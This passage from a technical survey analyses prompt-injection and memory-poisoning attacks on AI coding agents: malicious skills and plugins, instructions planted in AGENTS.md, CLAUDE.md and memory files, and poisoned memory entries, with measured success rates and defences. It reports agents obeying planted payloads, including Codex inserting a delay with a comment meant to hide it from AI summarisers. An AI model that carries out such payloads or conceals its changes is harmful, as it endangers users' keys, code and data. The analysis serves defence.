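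The harness can instead limit what the agent may do for a whole session. An agent reviewing a pull request often needs access only to the project that contains it. If the reviewer's agent had used an account restricted to that project, it could not have read the confidential page, however convincing the hidden comment was. But the agent also couldn't have checked how the change affected code in other projects, and someone would have to manage the extra accounts.

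This solution works less well for agentjacking. Restricting the agent's access to Sentry wouldn't protect the developer's machine, because the harm comes from the shell. An agent often needs to run programs to fix an error, so the restriction has to limit which files and network addresses those programs can reach.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a convenient place for hostile instructions because its purpose is to tell the agent what to do. An agent has some reason to treat a command in an error report as suspect, but the user installed the skill for the agent to follow. A user who checks only the skill's description won't see the instructions that could do harm. These might tell the agent to run a dangerous command, start a script in the skill's folder or alter its own memory files.

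*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, an August 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues that is separate from the TrojanForge paper. The researchers tested 2,826 malicious skill files covering 11 of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The skills succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time against Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% against Qwen Code.

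The difference between the two agents could come from their models or their harnesses. Both rates are high enough that a user shouldn't expect either agent to reject a hostile skill. The rates don't show how likely a user is to install one, because the researchers tested skills they already knew were malicious.

Plugins may make such skills easier to distribute. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packages containing skills and MCP server settings. Plugin authors, including attackers, can use it to write one package for several agents. If a plugin contains an MCP server, the harness starts the server's program, so an attacker can also use the plugin in a way that doesn't depend on the model.

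### Plugin4Shell

Reviewing a plugin protects users only if they receive the version that was reviewed. In September 2026, a set of findings called Plugin4Shell showed that four coding agents did not check this, so a plugin author could submit harmless code for review and then supply something different to users.

This resembles a rug pull but can do more damage, because a changed program can run without the model reading it, while a changed tool description works only if the model follows it. A malicious program in a plugin also has the user's privileges already and can act without the agent's tools, so the idea of a confused deputy explains little here. That idea applies to a skill made only of instructions, where the agent has to use its own tools for the attacker.

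An agent could close this gap by storing a hash of the reviewed files and refusing to install files that don't match it. Checking that the plugin comes from the expected address would not be enough, as the fork in the attack on Cline showed.

A matching hash proves only that the files haven't changed since someone reviewed them. The reviewer may have missed something, and the hash doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads later. A setup script like 0DIN's would still match its hash after the attacker changed the DNS record it reads.

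## Planted instructions in instruction files and memory files

A package's installation script can influence a coding agent long after the user removes the package, if the script edits files that the agent loads in later sessions. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code in 2026. A user asked the agent to set up a repository, Claude offered to install the project's npm packages, and the user approved. One package's installation script then ran with the user's privileges.

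The script overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine. It also added a hook to the user's global settings. Claude Code ran this hook before each prompt and added its output to the context. The script then changed the user's command-line configuration so that every launch would turn Claude Code's memory back on if the user had disabled it. All these changes were outside the repository, so deleting it would not have undone them.

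Cisco first planted a harmless note requiring every answer to begin with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied on every prompt. The researchers then planted notes that presented insecure practices as project requirements. When they asked where to keep an API key, Claude recommended a source file that would go into the repository, and gave no warning.

Cisco's own account of the attack demonstrates only that the notes spread across the sessions and projects of one user on one machine. The files that the script overwrote are in the user's home folder, so unlike a CLAUDE.md in the repository, they don't reach colleagues when someone shares the project's code. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, makes a broader claim in its introduction, that the attack shows a poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users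 and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts).

### What Anthropic changed and what it defended

Claude Code used to put the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md in its high-priority system prompt, but version 2.1.50 removed users' memories from that prompt. Claude Code still loads them at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic says Claude treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". A planted note therefore has lower priority than before, but a package can still write one. Cisco doesn't mention any change to hooks.

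Cisco expects the fix to reduce the risk significantly but reports no test of the attack on the new version. Experiments by Ye and colleagues give some reason for caution, because the models they tested relied more on a passage's style than on its label.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, so any script running as the user may change settings and memories. It added that the attack requires an untrusted repository, and that users are responsible for vetting the dependencies they install.

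The first argument seems to describe accurately how operating systems work. A script with the user's privileges can write to the disk without going through Claude Code, so no permission check in the harness would stop it. The same script could steal SSH keys or replace the Claude Code program.

OpenAI took a similar view of an attack on Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The developer had asked Codex to change a greeting. Following that file, Codex inserted a five-minute delay into the program, along with a comment meant to keep AI summarisers from mentioning it. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency. That is reasonable in this example, because the library was already part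 of the program and could have caused the delay itself. But the instruction file led Codex to put the delay in the project's own code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library.

Anthropic's second argument is weaker. Miasma spread through Red Hat's official packages, so checking the publisher would not have helped. In Cisco's attack, Claude itself proposed the installation, so the user was approving a step the agent had presented as routine.

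Even if a harness can't stop a script from editing its notes, it can make the edit easier to notice. Claude Code could store a hash of each memory file whenever Claude changes it and warn the user if the file has changed since. A script could also update the stored hash, so the check would catch only less careful attackers. Habler recommends recording where each memory came from and giving it an expiry date, which would eventually remove a planted note but not the hook.

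Anthropic has used a related argument about folders. Forever Security, which monitors AI agents, found that a page in a project could read files anywhere on the disk through Claude Desktop's built-in browser. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined the finding because the user had agreed to trust the folder, but accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day later. Claude Desktop is supposed to limit such a page to its project folder, which would be pointless if trusting the folder gave the page access to the whole disk.

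### Reflected and stored attacks

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares planted memories to cross-site scripting, an older web security problem in which an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver hostile code to someone's browser. In the reflected form, the code is part of a link and the site repeats it in the page it sends back, so each victim has to open the attacker's link. In the stored form, the attacker saves the code on a page of the site, for example in a comment, and it runs in the browser of everyone who opens that page.

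An ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the reflected form. In agentjacking, for instance, the fake error report affects the agent only during a task that involves fetching it. A line planted in CLAUDE.md resembles the stored form, because the attacker has to write it only once and the harness then loads it in every session, whatever the task.

A planted line that rarely works can still be dangerous if the agent reads it in every session. If the line had a 10% chance of working in each session, and the sessions were independent, the probability of it working at least once in twenty sessions would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real sessions aren't independent, because the agent may delete the line in one session or leave something behind that changes the next.

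Planted instructions differ from stored scripts in two ways. A browser runs a stored script every time, whereas a model can refuse an instruction. But a website can convert stored text into harmless characters before displaying it, and a harness has no equivalent, because an agent's notes are useful only if the model can act on them. In systems that retrieve a few memories for each task, the planted entry must also be among those retrieved.

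### Getting the text into the file

A stored attack requires a way to write to the file. Gadgil and colleagues tried to make agents do this by giving them hostile outside content, and found that the agents rarely overwrote their own trusted files. This is encouraging because the test workspace made such writes easy by telling the agent to save anything that might be useful later, without asking the user. However, the researchers describe these attempts as an initial exploration and give no counts, so this finding is much less certain than their other results.

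Other evidence suggests that agents can be less careful. In Meged's attack on OpenAI's triage workflow, an issue led one Codex run to create an AGENTS.md that the next run obeyed. It may be easier to get an agent to create a new file than to rewrite an established one. A benchmark from Concordia University used 696 hostile variants of six GitHub issues, and *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a headline success rate of 79% with AGENTS.md as the target. If this means that agents rewrote the file, outside content changes instruction files far more often than *Bad Memory* suggests.

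An attacker may not need to get the agent to write the malicious instructions. Developers publish their CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files for others to copy, and a user who pastes one into a project adopts every line. Gadgil and colleagues therefore planted their payloads directly in the files and measured the effects.

### Three payloads in one workspace

The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer called Jordan Kim, with a small library of graph algorithms and some notes on personal finance. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They paired each payload with its own file and its own harmless request.

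- The key-reading rule was in the CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md of the coding folder, which the harness loads automatically. It required every new Python file to include code that reads the user's private SSH key and prints it, supposedly for a licence audit. The user asked for a new search algorithm.
- The installation rule was in a file of coding preferences, which the agent had to decide to open. It required an old version of PyYAML, a Python library with known vulnerabilities in that version, supposedly because the project's tests needed it. The user made the same request.
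- The card rule was in a file of general behaviour, which the agent also had to open. It required a recommendation for an Amex credit card in answer to any question about finance. The user asked how to manage everyday spending.

The key-reading code did not send the key anywhere, so a success in that test means the agent wrote dangerous code, not that an attacker received a key. The researchers ran each combination of model and payload ten times in a single session.

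| Model | Added key-reading code | Made the planted installation | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Differences between the columns could come from the payload or the file, so the table can't show which goal is easiest to achieve. The models differ widely within a column.

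Opus 4.7 never added the key-reading code, but in nine of ten sessions it followed the planted instruction to install a library version with known flaws. Code that prints a private key is plainly dangerous, but an instruction to install a particular version looks ordinary because projects often require one. The model has to recall the flaws to see the danger. In the remaining session, Opus recalled them, declined to install the library and planned to use a safe function instead, so it evidently had the knowledge it needed but seldom applied it.

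Although GPT-5.2 scored 0% for the installation, it accepted the rule as genuine, copied it into AGENTS.md and told the user to carry out the installation. Codex loads AGENTS.md automatically, so the rule ended up in a more reliable place than the one the attacker had chosen.

The card rule is the hardest of the three to classify, because a user might really have such a preference. Opus detected that the rule contradicted a brand-neutrality policy elsewhere in the workspace. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time.

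### What ten trials can establish

A result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions from small samples). Opus's 0% and GPT-5.2's 30% for the key-reading code could therefore reflect the same underlying rate. The interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%, so Opus usually carries out the planted installation, but the exact rate remains uncertain.

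The paper's later experiments with several sessions help gauge this uncertainty, because they often begin with what appears to be the same first session and so repeat the measurement. Opus made the planted installation in 90%, 70%, 70% and 80% of these first sessions, or 31 out of 40 overall, with an interval of 62% to 88%. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 40% to 80%. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two cells in the table may therefore be due to chance.

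Combining the experiments gives stronger evidence for some of the zero results. Opus had the key-reading rule in 70 sessions and never added the code, which lowers the upper limit on how often it would do so to about 5%. This limit is slightly optimistic because some of the sessions followed others in the same workspace. It also applies only to this wording of the rule, and an attacker can keep rewriting a payload until it works, as TrojanForge did.

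### Refusal is not removal

In the repeated-attack design, the researchers ran three sessions in the same workspace and kept every change the agent made. The first session was the same as before. In the second, the user asked for something unrelated to the attack, such as an overview of the project. In the third, the user made the original kind of request again, with a different algorithm for the two coding payloads. The researchers calculated the persistence rate, the share of trials in which the payload was still in the memory files at the end.

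Each cell gives the attack success rate in the first and third sessions, followed by the persistence rate.

| Model | Key-reading code | Planted installation | Card recommendation | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100%; kept in 100% | 80%, then 10%; kept in 100% | 10%, then 0%; kept in 60% | 86.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0%; kept in 100% | 70%, then 90%; kept in 100% | 0%, then 0%; kept in 90% | 96.7% |
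| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0%; kept in 0% | 0%, then 0%; kept in 100% | 40%, then 20%; kept in 50% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0%; kept in 20% | 80%, then 10%; kept in 100% | 100%, then 90%; kept in 100% | 73.3% |

Opus refused two of the three payloads in every trial, yet it had the highest persistence rate. When it found the card rule, Opus identified it as a likely prompt injection, ignored it, recommended deleting it and asked the user for permission. The rule stayed in the file in nine trials out of ten. Opus also flagged the key-reading rule as unsafe but left it in place every time.

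This matters because the next session may use a different model. A user close to a usage limit might switch from Opus to Haiku, or Opus might give part of the work to a subagent running a cheaper model. Haiku added the key-reading code in 80% of single sessions. A refusal protects only the session in which it happens, and the next model to read the file may still follow the payload.

Opus's behaviour is still defensible. An agent that deletes any rule it finds suspicious could remove a legitimate one, and an attacker could exploit this to remove a project's security policy. The description of the experiment doesn't mention a user answering Opus's question, so the results don't show how often the payload would survive if someone did. The measured rate is the relevant one when an agent runs unattended, because nobody is there to answer.

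*Bad Memory* includes a table in which the Claude models have higher persistence rates than the Codex models, with means of about 92% for the two Claude models and 62% for the two Codex models. One passage in the paper states the reverse, but a later passage agrees with the table. In the repeated-attack design, the whole gap comes from the key-reading rule, which the Claude models always kept and the Codex models usually replaced with a security rule. The two pairs have identical averages for the other two payloads.

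In the third session, Haiku and GPT-5.5 carried out the planted installation much less often than they had the first time, because the library was already on the machine. The attack had succeeded by then, so the lower success rates don't mean that the models had become more resistant.

Haiku's rate for the key-reading code rose from 60% to 100%. The researchers explain that the first session left the code in a new source file, so Haiku later found it there and responded with less suspicion. The rise from six of ten trials to all ten could be chance (p ≈ 0.09 on Fisher's exact test), but the explanation implies that a user who deletes the rule from CLAUDE.md also has to search the source files for code the rule produced.

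### Two attacks in sequence

The researchers also ran sequences in which the first and third sessions tested different payloads. The order made a large difference to two of the models, Opus and GPT-5.5. Neither made the planted installation if the key-reading rule had come first, but after the card rule, Opus made it in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 30%.

Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an obvious attack makes these models suspicious of later ones. But each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, so any suspicion has to carry over through the files. Opus never deleted the key-reading rule in these sequences, so Claude Code would have loaded it again alongside the installation rule, and seeing the obvious attack again may have protected Opus. GPT-5.5 kept both payloads in only 30% of the sequences, so the security rules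 it wrote for itself are a more likely explanation in its case.

The two Claude models also had higher persistence in this design, which counts a sequence as persistent only if both payloads survive. Their mean was 87.5%, compared with about 32% for the two Codex models. In sequences without the key-reading rule, the means were 87.5% and 42.5%, so the Codex models' edits aren't limited to rules about private keys.

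### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

Instead of rewriting a trusted file, an attacker can put a new one where an agent will start. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported finding such a file on a customer's computer. Its software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was running.

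A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested a harmless demonstration page from Forever. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but this protection doesn't apply to an AGENTS.md because it is only text. The user still has to start an agent in Downloads, perhaps to tidy the folder or work on a new file.

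According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. As with repositories, the user's decision to trust the folder also covers files that arrive later.

Forever tested the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Before starting on the user's task, Codex added an MCP server to its global settings, whose start command installed the package. Every later Codex session would run that command, in any project. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. The file was a 13-kilobyte document written like routine engineering guidelines. The researchers attribute the attack's success to the file's length and dull tone, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Most of the tests used a harmless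 substitute that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once.

Claude Code was harder to manipulate, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. In this CLAUDE.md, they presented a settings change as pointing Claude Code to a company's internal gateway. The change actually sent its requests, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. They used a captured token to authenticate to Anthropic's service as the user. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could also respond in place of the model and return tool calls for Claude Code to run.

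Forever says Claude followed through about 50% of the time, but reports differ on what the figure measures. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change, Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) to the handling of remote code, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* to the whole chain. Help Net Security's reading is the most likely, because the quotation in its report directly follows a description of the settings change. Forever gives a separate figure, about a fifth, for tests in which its code ran within the same session.

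Several parts of the case remain unverified:

- Nobody has established how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website. BleepingComputer's test shows that this is possible, not that it happened.
- The success rates are Forever's own, and Help Net Security gives neither the number of trials nor the model versions.
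- Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic adds that Claude Code started there more than 1,300 times. Neither gives the total number of sessions, and customers of a company that monitors agents may not be typical users.
- The purpose of the attack is unclear. David describes function-color as part of a campaign against Windows, but the planted file used a macOS tool to install it.

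Settings that redirect Claude Code have also appeared outside Forever's laboratory. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two unrelated files submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, that sent Claude Code's requests to third-party servers. Whoever runs such a server can read the user's prompts and source code. Both files contained an API key, and the operator behind one of them sold access for cryptocurrency, so some users may have installed the files deliberately to get cheaper access. The files are evidence that the technique is in use, but not that anyone planted them on a victim's machine.

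Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is true of the model, but the harness could be made safer. Browsers mark the files they download, and operating systems check for that mark and ask the user before running a downloaded program. A harness could check for the same mark and ask before loading an AGENTS.md. Codex could also require the user to review each new MCP server, as it already does for hooks. Neither change would depend on the model detecting a problem in 13 kilobytes of engineering guidelines.

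## Poisoning memories that an agent writes and retrieves itself

Claude Code loads the top of MEMORY.md in every session, including any line an attacker has planted there. If a system instead retrieves only a few stored memories for each task, the attacker must both get a false entry into the store and make the search return it at the right moment.

### Two operations and three stages

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this kind of memory as two operations. (Their team is separate from the Yang team that built TrojanForge.) When session t ends, the system writes:

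`M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)`

M_{t-1} is the memory left by the previous session. τ_t is the record of session t, including the request, the tool calls, the tools' output and the final answer. U stands for whatever the system does with that record, such as storing it word for word, extracting separate facts or merging it with older entries. Before session t begins, the system retrieves:

`c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)`

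Here x_t is the user's request, ρ is the search, and c_t is the set of entries the search returns. The harness joins c_t to the request before the model starts work.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent in session 5 to summarise a web page about packaging. An outsider has added a sentence to the page claiming that the developer's project now uploads its releases to a new server, which the outsider controls. The agent summarises the page and does nothing harmful, but the page's text is part of τ_5, and U stores the claim in M_5 as a fact about the project. In session 6, the developer asks for a spelling correction, and the search returns nothing about releases. In session 7, the developer asks the agent to publish a release. ρ(M_6, x_7) returns the false entry, and the agent uploads the release to the outsider's server. The web page is no longer in the context, and the entry looks like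 something the agent learned about the project.

The attack fails if the system doesn't store the payload, if the search doesn't return it, or if the model doesn't act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the system stores 80% of payloads, the search returns 50% of those stored, and the model acts on 40% of those returned. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. Many published figures cover only one of these stages, so an attack with a reported rate of 80% or 90% may still fail most of the time.

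### MINJA and its retest

In 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues published MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), which plants entries in an agent's memory through ordinary questions. The attacker needs only a normal account on an agent whose memory several users share. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and retests it on an agent that answers questions about hospital records.

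Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's records have moved to B's number. The agent concludes that it should look up B, answers with B's data, and stores the exchange as an example. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, until the stored entry is plausible and hard to spot in an audit. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may retrieve the entry, follow it, and return B's data.

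The MINJA paper reported that over 95% of injections succeeded, with an attack success rate above 70% on most datasets. According to Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, those tests mostly used agents with little in their memory. Their retest used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. The agent ranked memory entries by how few single-character edits would turn each one into the new question.

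| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The last two rows also used four attack queries instead of two, but this made little difference on its own. Only two of the six genuine entries concerned patient A, but they were enough because they mentioned only A and so resembled the doctor's question more closely than a poisoned entry that also mentioned B. Llama stored almost every poisoned entry but followed none of them when it retrieved three at a time.

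Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but their experiment can't establish this. Entries about other patients hardly compete with the poisoned one when the question is about patient A. The difficulty depends on how many genuine entries resemble the question more closely than the poisoned one does, and an attacker could choose a patient about whom the agent has stored nothing.

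Better evidence comes from *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested MINJA on personal, medical and financial agents that each started with 2,000 genuine entries. When the agents stored text word for word, MINJA succeeded in 6% to 45% of queries. With three systems that extract and rewrite text before storing it, success rates were 11–26% for A-Mem, 1–3% for LangMem and 3–14% for Mem0. The researchers explain that extraction discards or splits up the chain of reasoning that MINJA depends on. They had little reason to maximize MINJA's success, because they were comparing it with their own attack. But both retests indicate that the original figures don't apply to a well-filled memory, particularly one that rewrites what it stores.

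### Entries built to survive storage and retrieval

Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison to get past the rewriting. The attacker chooses a short trigger phrase and writes a sentence in which the trigger and the payload depend on each other, so that the system stores them as one fact. The trigger resembles a name because rewriting tends to leave names unchanged. The search compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning, so an optimisation program also adjusts the trigger to make requests containing it match the poisoned entry.

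MemPoison succeeded in 77% to 95% of queries containing its trigger phrase, across the same three memory systems and three agents. Without the linking sentence, its success rate on Mem0 was zero. The attacker also has to get the trigger phrase into a later session, for example by planting it in a document the user will ask the agent to read.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger because it targets a topic. In a single interaction, the attacker submits a passage full of words common to the topic, followed by a short string meant to make the model produce a chosen output. On a system called MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the passage for 46.5% of related questions and gave the chosen output in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the rates were 37.2% and 48.6%, for an overall rate of 18.1%.

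The attacker needs the model's weights to find the string. A string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 3- and 14-billion versions, but one optimised for two sizes together worked in 37% of retrievals on one and 64% on the other. The attack is also better suited to systems that store the original text, since rewriting may destroy the string. Coding agents that run proprietary models and summarise their sessions are therefore less exposed to this attack than to a false statement in plain English.

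### One payload in five memory systems

MemoryDojo tests payloads written in plain language, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers append one payload to the output of one tool, usually in the first session, and then have the agent carry out ordinary requests. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the payload for each system using feedback from trial runs.

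This table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. Each cell gives the rate for the original payload, then the rate for the rewritten one.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the payload | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
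| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

Graphiti and Mem0 have the same 8% rate for the original payload, but they stop it at different stages. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often loses the payload then, but it retrieves nearly every payload it does store. Graphiti almost always stores the payload, but its search returns only relations between people and things, so it often doesn't return the payload. A defender who measured only storage would wrongly rank Graphiti among the weakest systems.

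Rewriting the payload helped the attack mainly at the last stage, when the agent acts on what it has retrieved. In Letta, the share of retrievals that led the agent to obey the payload rose from 24% to 64%. The rewritten payloads also often took effect after the session in which they arrived. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 19% of the sessions where it first read the payload but in 44% of later tasks, so a monitor that checked only for immediate misbehaviour would miss many attacks.

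A false entry can also produce copies of itself. When the agent acts on the entry, the record of that session goes through U and may become a new entry that describes the attacker's instruction as normal practice. With the rewritten payloads in A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one such copy, and 13% retrieved only copies, so deleting the original entry would have made no difference in those sessions.

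The benchmark supports the idea that genuine entries crowd out false ones. In 31 sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. The agent then followed the payload in 5% of later tasks with Memora or A-MEM, 3% with Mem0, 2% with Graphiti and none with Letta. But an attack that publishes a release or sends a password needs to succeed only once, and the agent still carried out the attack at least once in 45% of runs with Memora and 31% with A-MEM.

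### How readily an agent remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways the write operation U can start. An agent may follow an instruction in a text to save something, or an instruction in its system prompt to save anything useful. It may summarise a long session when the context fills up. Some agents also turn a completed task into a skill for later use, so a harmful step in the task can become part of a standing procedure.

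A June 2026 study tested two general-purpose open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases with the same model, gpt-oss-120b. HERMES stored 67% of the payloads and OpenClaw stored 34%. The study calls this the attack success rate, although it measures only storage. Once stored, a payload changed the agent's later behaviour in 65% of cases for HERMES and 17% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

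Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness. HERMES saves information more freely, and it puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, much as Claude Code loads MEMORY.md. A payload in HERMES therefore skips the retrieval stage, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap was widest for payloads that read as plain facts with no instruction. HERMES stored 65% of these, and OpenClaw stored 8%.

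Agents that keep nearly everything are even easier to poison. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent five kinds of office assistant emails with hidden payloads, such as a false notice that a colleague's address had changed. About 98% of the payloads entered memory, which is unsurprising because such agents tend to retain every interaction. About 60% later influenced the agent.

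### Storing an instruction without obeying it

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages separately on six recent models, using an attack called sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker plants text that makes an assistant save a false statement about its user, and hides that text in a document, web page or repository. The statement has no effect until the user makes a related request. Some statements concerned preferences or beliefs. Others concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files, and the researchers tested these in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

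When the models themselves chose what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the action-related statements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. A memory manager, a separate model that selects entries, returned a stored statement for 94% to 98% of related requests but 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a statement was in the context of a related request, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it is how often the models acted on a statement after it was retrieved.

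Sonnet's low overall risk came almost entirely from refusing to store the statement. Multiplying its three rates gives about 4%, close to the bottom of the 3% to 66% range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for the whole attack on related requests. If a false entry entered Sonnet's memory by another route, such as a malicious installation script or a different model using the same store, Sonnet would have little protection, since it followed 60% of the entries it was shown.

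Pulipaka's team also took attacks that had already worked and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false statement in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often a new attack would work, because the team selected only successful ones.

In the reverse pattern, a model stores an instruction and then seems to ignore it, but the instruction may still take effect in a different task. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, gave email agents a forged compliance rule requiring them to copy outgoing messages to an outside address. When the user asked for a draft in a later session, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also almost never sent an email. When the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, the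 three models leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

### What carries over to coding agents

None of these memory experiments used a coding agent. OpenClaw and HERMES come closest to one because they can work with files and run scripts, which some of the tasks set by Dash's team required. The other agents handled email, travel, banking, medical records or conversation. Leong tested coding agents that review pull requests, but each test was a single task with no memory between sessions. Torres and colleagues list coding agents among the practical uses that research on long-term memory has neglected.

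The three stages apply to any agent that stores and searches its own notes. The rates are much less likely to transfer, for reasons that differ by stage:

- Storage depends on who decides what to save. Gadgil's team found that coding agents rarely overwrote their own trusted files when they read hostile content. A system that automatically extracts facts after every session gives the model no such chance to decline, so adding one to a coding agent could make it easier to poison.
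- Retrieval may be easier in a coding project. The false statements about users surfaced mostly in related requests, and a developer builds, tests and releases the same project again and again. The project's genuine notes cover the same subjects, though, so a false note about the test command competes with true ones.
- Obedience could go either way. A note about a package server looks like ordinary project knowledge, and Opus 4.7 usually accepted a planted instruction to install a particular library version. But a coding agent can check a note against the repository's files, whereas an email agent often has nothing to check a new address against.

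### Recording where a memory came from

Screening incoming text for hostile instructions catches only some attacks. The best of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of payloads with recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those that looked like legitimate content. For example, nothing in the sentence "releases go to this server" shows that it is false. A system can judge the claim better if it knows whether it came from the developer or a web page.

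Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, so the search can rank entries from untrusted sources lower or leave them out. In the earlier example, the entry about the release server would include the web page's address, and the agent could ask the developer about it before uploading anything.

The label is hard to maintain. A system that merges a web page and a user's remark into one summary has to decide which label the summary gets. The copies found in MemoryDojo would also look trustworthy, because they come from the agent's own sessions. To prevent this, the system would have to mark as untrusted everything written after a session that retrieved an untrusted entry. General information-flow defences follow the same rule, and its drawback is that untrusted labels spread until they cover notes the user relies on.

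### Limiting what a memory may authorise

An agent can use a memory as information without treating it as permission to act. For example, it might fill in a form with a remembered server address but still need the user's approval for the upload. Leong tested a version of this by telling email agents in the system prompt never to send messages to an address the user had not given in the current session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs across nine open-weight models, because most of the models followed the forged compliance rule instead.

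The harness could enforce the same rule by checking each recipient against the user's request before sending anything. A false memory could still mislead the model, but the model couldn't act on it. However, the user would have to supply addresses already stored in the agent's memory, which removes one of the main benefits of having one.

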